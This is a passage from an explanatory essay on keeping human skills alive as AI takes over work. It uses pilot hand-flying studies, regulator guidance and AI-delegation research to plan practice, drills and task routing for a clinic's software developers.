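Later research supports counting recent practice instead of years of experience. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand without the usual guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total flying experience did. The study didn't assign pilots to long or short routes, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap. Still, the results suggest that the clinics' most experienced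 developer needs practice too.

### Advice instead of quotas

US and European regulators give advice on hand-flying during ordinary flights but set no minimum. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported a rise in handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload is low. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) also suggested that pilots sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps whole flights. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". Instead, the captain decides each time, based on the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

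This approach keeps practice away from the worst moments, which a quota might not do if people rush to meet it at the end of the month. But practice may never happen. The FAA later prepared a survey asking 324 airlines and other operators how they had responded to its 2017 advice.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) says that airlines should carefully assess when pilots may practise hand-flying on commercial flights. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends that airlines use flight data to check whether hand-flying leads to more or larger deviations, and adjust their policies accordingly.

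The clinics' manager could combine these approaches by setting how often each developer must practise, letting the developer choose the day, and tracking how many faults result. The developer could postpone practice during a busy week, but not indefinitely.

### Practising the part that the machine does

People can practise regularly and still leave the most important step to the machine. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots, 11 of whom at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to practise but left on the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two practised with both off. Casner and colleagues conclude that following the flight director by hand probably isn't enough to keep pilots sharp at scanning their instruments.

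None of the 16 pilots practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. When they had to do so in the simulator, only one completed the exercise without a mistake. Nearly all could still work the equipment. Their more serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. They had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so a lack of flying wasn't the problem.

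Trifonov and Levit similarly argue that, in a software outage, the skill worth protecting is working out why the service failed. An AI can produce a patch that restores service, but if a developer applies that patch by hand, the AI has still done the diagnosis. Under their "developmental function allocation", the manager would choose which step to protect before work starts, based on what beginners usually get wrong and what people would need to do in a failure. A log should also record separately whether the developer was asked for a diagnosis, attempted one and could justify it.

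### AI-free periods

An AI-free day makes people do whole tasks, including the steps they would otherwise hand to AI. But if the clinics' developers spend AI-free Fridays making small wording changes, they will get no practice at finding faults.

The evidence so far isn't encouraging, whether from the Polish doctors, who still did much of their work without AI, or from the simulated AI-free days in *The enrichment paradox*. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo in 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

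### Trying before seeing the AI's answer

Another option, which designers call cognitive forcing, is to let people use AI on every task but make them think first. Riva and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which 199 US adults made decisions with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing them the suggestion with an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so if a manager lets developers choose their own settings, few are likely to choose these.

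The experiment measured how much people relied on the AI during the session, not what they could do without it months later. Attempting a task first could plausibly preserve skill, because people have to recall what they know and commit to an answer before comparing it with the AI's. But showing the AI's answer first doesn't always prevent learning. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, which Riva and colleagues also review, ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' scores on unaided tests by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week. Students who used the AI for explanations gained more than those who had it write for them.

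Asking for a first attempt can also become a formality. Trifonov and Levit warn that an AI's questions can be so leading that the learner just fills in the last step of the AI's reasoning. If the AI asks, "Could two clinics be using the same appointment number?", the developer only has to check whether that is true. A better first question would be, "What do the missing appointments have in common?"

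Both papers recommend this approach mainly for people who are still learning. Riva and colleagues note that in other cases a first attempt may only slow work down. They propose matching the amount of friction to competence, for example by requiring an independent judgment only from people who score below a threshold. Trifonov and Levit also expect little benefit for people who have already mastered the step or who lack the knowledge to attempt it. Limiting first attempts in this way makes sense for learning, but experts may need occasional ones to keep a skill they would otherwise stop using.

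Trifonov and Levit propose testing the idea by randomly assigning learners either to attempt a step before seeing the solution or to see the solution first and then explain it. Both groups would get the same final explanation and later do a new version of the task without help.

Friction added for practice should come at different times from friction added for oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, recommends asking for more human effort when a task is critical or the AI is uncertain, and less otherwise, because people who get too many approval requests start to approve by habit. For practice, the manager should ask for a first attempt when the developer hasn't used the skill for a while, even if the AI is certain of the answer.

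### Withdrawing support as a junior improves

Junior workers may need help to attempt a task at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a system that tracks their skills and gives them tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. The AI would provide templates or do part of the work, then withdraw this help as they improved. The paper recommends this over having them watch the AI work.

The clinics' newcomer might first write one part of a module the AI has designed, then design a module from a template, and eventually design one alone, with the AI checking it before release.

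The paper doesn't test this proposal, but a field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, described by Riva and colleagues, shows why a plan for withdrawing support may be necessary. Over three months, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the lawyers who had used it did better, but the advantage was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. The later task was marking up a document instead of drafting one, so it may have missed something the juniors learned about drafting. Still, doing better work with AI didn't guarantee that they had become better at related work without it.

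A manager should therefore decide when to withdraw support by looking at what a junior can do unaided. If the manager looks only at finished modules, a junior with good AI help will seem ready too early. Similarly, students who used Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor did better in practice but not in the exam.

### Routing some work to people on purpose

*Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes that a system that allocates work should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, accepting "minor inefficiencies" to keep people able to do the work and judge it. According to the paper, deskilling is especially likely when the system consistently sends certain kinds of task to AI, as a system that only minimises cost would.

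The paper doesn't say how many tasks people should get or how to choose them, though this strongly affects how much practice each person gets. Suppose that the booking system has 12 serious faults a year, and the allocation system sends one in six to one of the four developers, chosen at random. Each developer then gets a fault only every two years on average, and has a 60 per cent chance of getting none in a given year.

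A better system would record when each developer last diagnosed a fault and send the next suitable one to whoever has waited longest. If people took four of the twelve faults, each developer could diagnose one a year. If four was too many, or if most of the faults were too urgent for practice, the manager could have developers diagnose old faults on a test copy instead.

This proposal works well with developmental function allocation. The allocation system decides which task a person gets, and the manager decides which step of it the AI must leave alone. Without the manager's decision, a developer who is assigned a fault might ask the AI for the answer.

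*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests another safeguard for experts who judge work done by others. They could write down the reasons for each judgment, or list in advance how a plan might fail. This takes less time than doing the task, but it probably does more to preserve the skill of judging plans than the skill of making them.

### Drills for rare failures

Recovery drills give people practice that live work rarely provides, but they can become too familiar. In Casner and colleagues' study, 7 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised recognising puzzling instrument readings during their regular training. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures in the test. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because training covers only a few familiar failures. The sample was small and the pilots reported their own training, so we can't conclude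 that the practice was useless. Even so, the results show that having done a drill is poor evidence that someone can handle a new failure.

Drills should also copy the test by secretly disabling warnings. Casner and colleagues turned off the system that normally alerts pilots to instrument failures, without telling the pilots. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 12 still drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who didn't check the other altimeters.

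The colleague who prepares the clinics' drill should therefore break the test copy in a different way each time, and sometimes switch off the error alerts. The manager could also plant errors in the AI's proposed solution to see whether the developer checks it against other evidence.

Software teams have an advantage over airlines because they can practice on a test copy that runs the same code as the real system. The copy must be up to date, because developers who drill on last year's database may learn a procedure that would fail on the current one.

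### Spending the same 20 per cent in three ways

The effect of a minimum human share depends on where people spend it. The clinics' eight high-value tasks take ten hours each, or 80 hours a month, so a 20 per cent share gives the four developers 16 hours between them. With invented workloads and the earlier rates of €50 an hour for a developer and €2 for the AI, the manager could spend those hours in three ways:

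| | Routine live work | Hard live cases | Drills on a test copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 16 hours covers | Eight two-hour changes | Two eight-hour faults | One four-hour recovery for each developer |
| What it preserves | Everyday coding and familiarity with the system | Diagnosis and judgment, for whoever gets the case | Recovery from rare failures |
| What it misses | Hard faults and recovery | Failures that haven't happened | The current state of the live system, and faults that nobody thought to simulate |
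| Risk to patients | Low | Highest | None |
| Extra cost per month | €768 | €768, plus any harm from delays | €800, plus preparation |

Drills cost barely more than live work, even though they produce nothing the clinics can use, because an hour of live practice saves only the €2 that the AI would have cost. The work done in live practice was worth more when AI was expensive or unavailable. Preparing the drills may cost more than the lost output. If preparation takes a colleague four hours a month, the total rises to €1,000.

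Hard live cases give the most realistic practice in diagnosis, but they carry the most risk. Suppose developers get 10 per cent of hard cases wrong when they work alone and the AI gets 2 per cent wrong. With two cases a month, giving them to developers instead of the AI would cause about two extra faulty repairs a year. But if the AI checks each developer's solution before release and catches 80 per cent of the errors, only about one faulty repair gets through every two years, the same as with the AI alone. The developer still gets the practice, and the main drawback is the extra time. During an outage, when every hour matters, the AI should go first and the developer can work through the fault afterwards.

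Routine live work is the weakest choice for experienced developers, but it may suit newcomers, who can't yet diagnose hard faults. It also keeps people familiar with the live system, as the shift requirement does for reactor operators. But if the rule specifies only a percentage, people under pressure will probably choose routine work because it is the easiest to fit in.

### When to practise

The timing of practice matters too. Take the earlier invented learning curve for restoring the patient records, in which experience halves every six months. Suppose that a developer does four practice restorations a year. Once each pattern has settled, the curve gives these results:

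| Four restorations a year | Average time over the year | Time just before the next practice |
|---|---|---|
| All in January | 6.7 hours | 8.0 hours |
| One each quarter | 6.5 hours | 6.9 hours |

The averages are almost the same, but a developer who practises only in January is more than an hour slower by December. A failure can happen long after the last practice, so the manager should care about the slowest time. The developers could also take their turns in different weeks, so that someone has always practised recently.

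How often people need to practise depends on the skill. The 1971 pilot study suggests that occasional practice is enough to maintain well-learned physical skills, but that people need more frequent practice to remember procedures and recognise problems. Most of the developers' work is of the second kind. The manager could start with quarterly practice and shorten the interval for anyone whose first attempt is too slow or leaves errors behind.

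The percentage still matters, because very few hours can't cover many skills. But 20 per cent of the high-value work is 48 hours a quarter, enough for a sensible mix. Four recovery drills at 6.9 hours each take about 28 hours, and two hard faults take another 16, leaving about four hours to prepare the drills. Developers would then do only 7 per cent of the live high-value work. This plan would break a rule requiring a 20 per cent share of live work, even though developers could meet that rule by spending all 48 hours on routine changes and never restoring a database.
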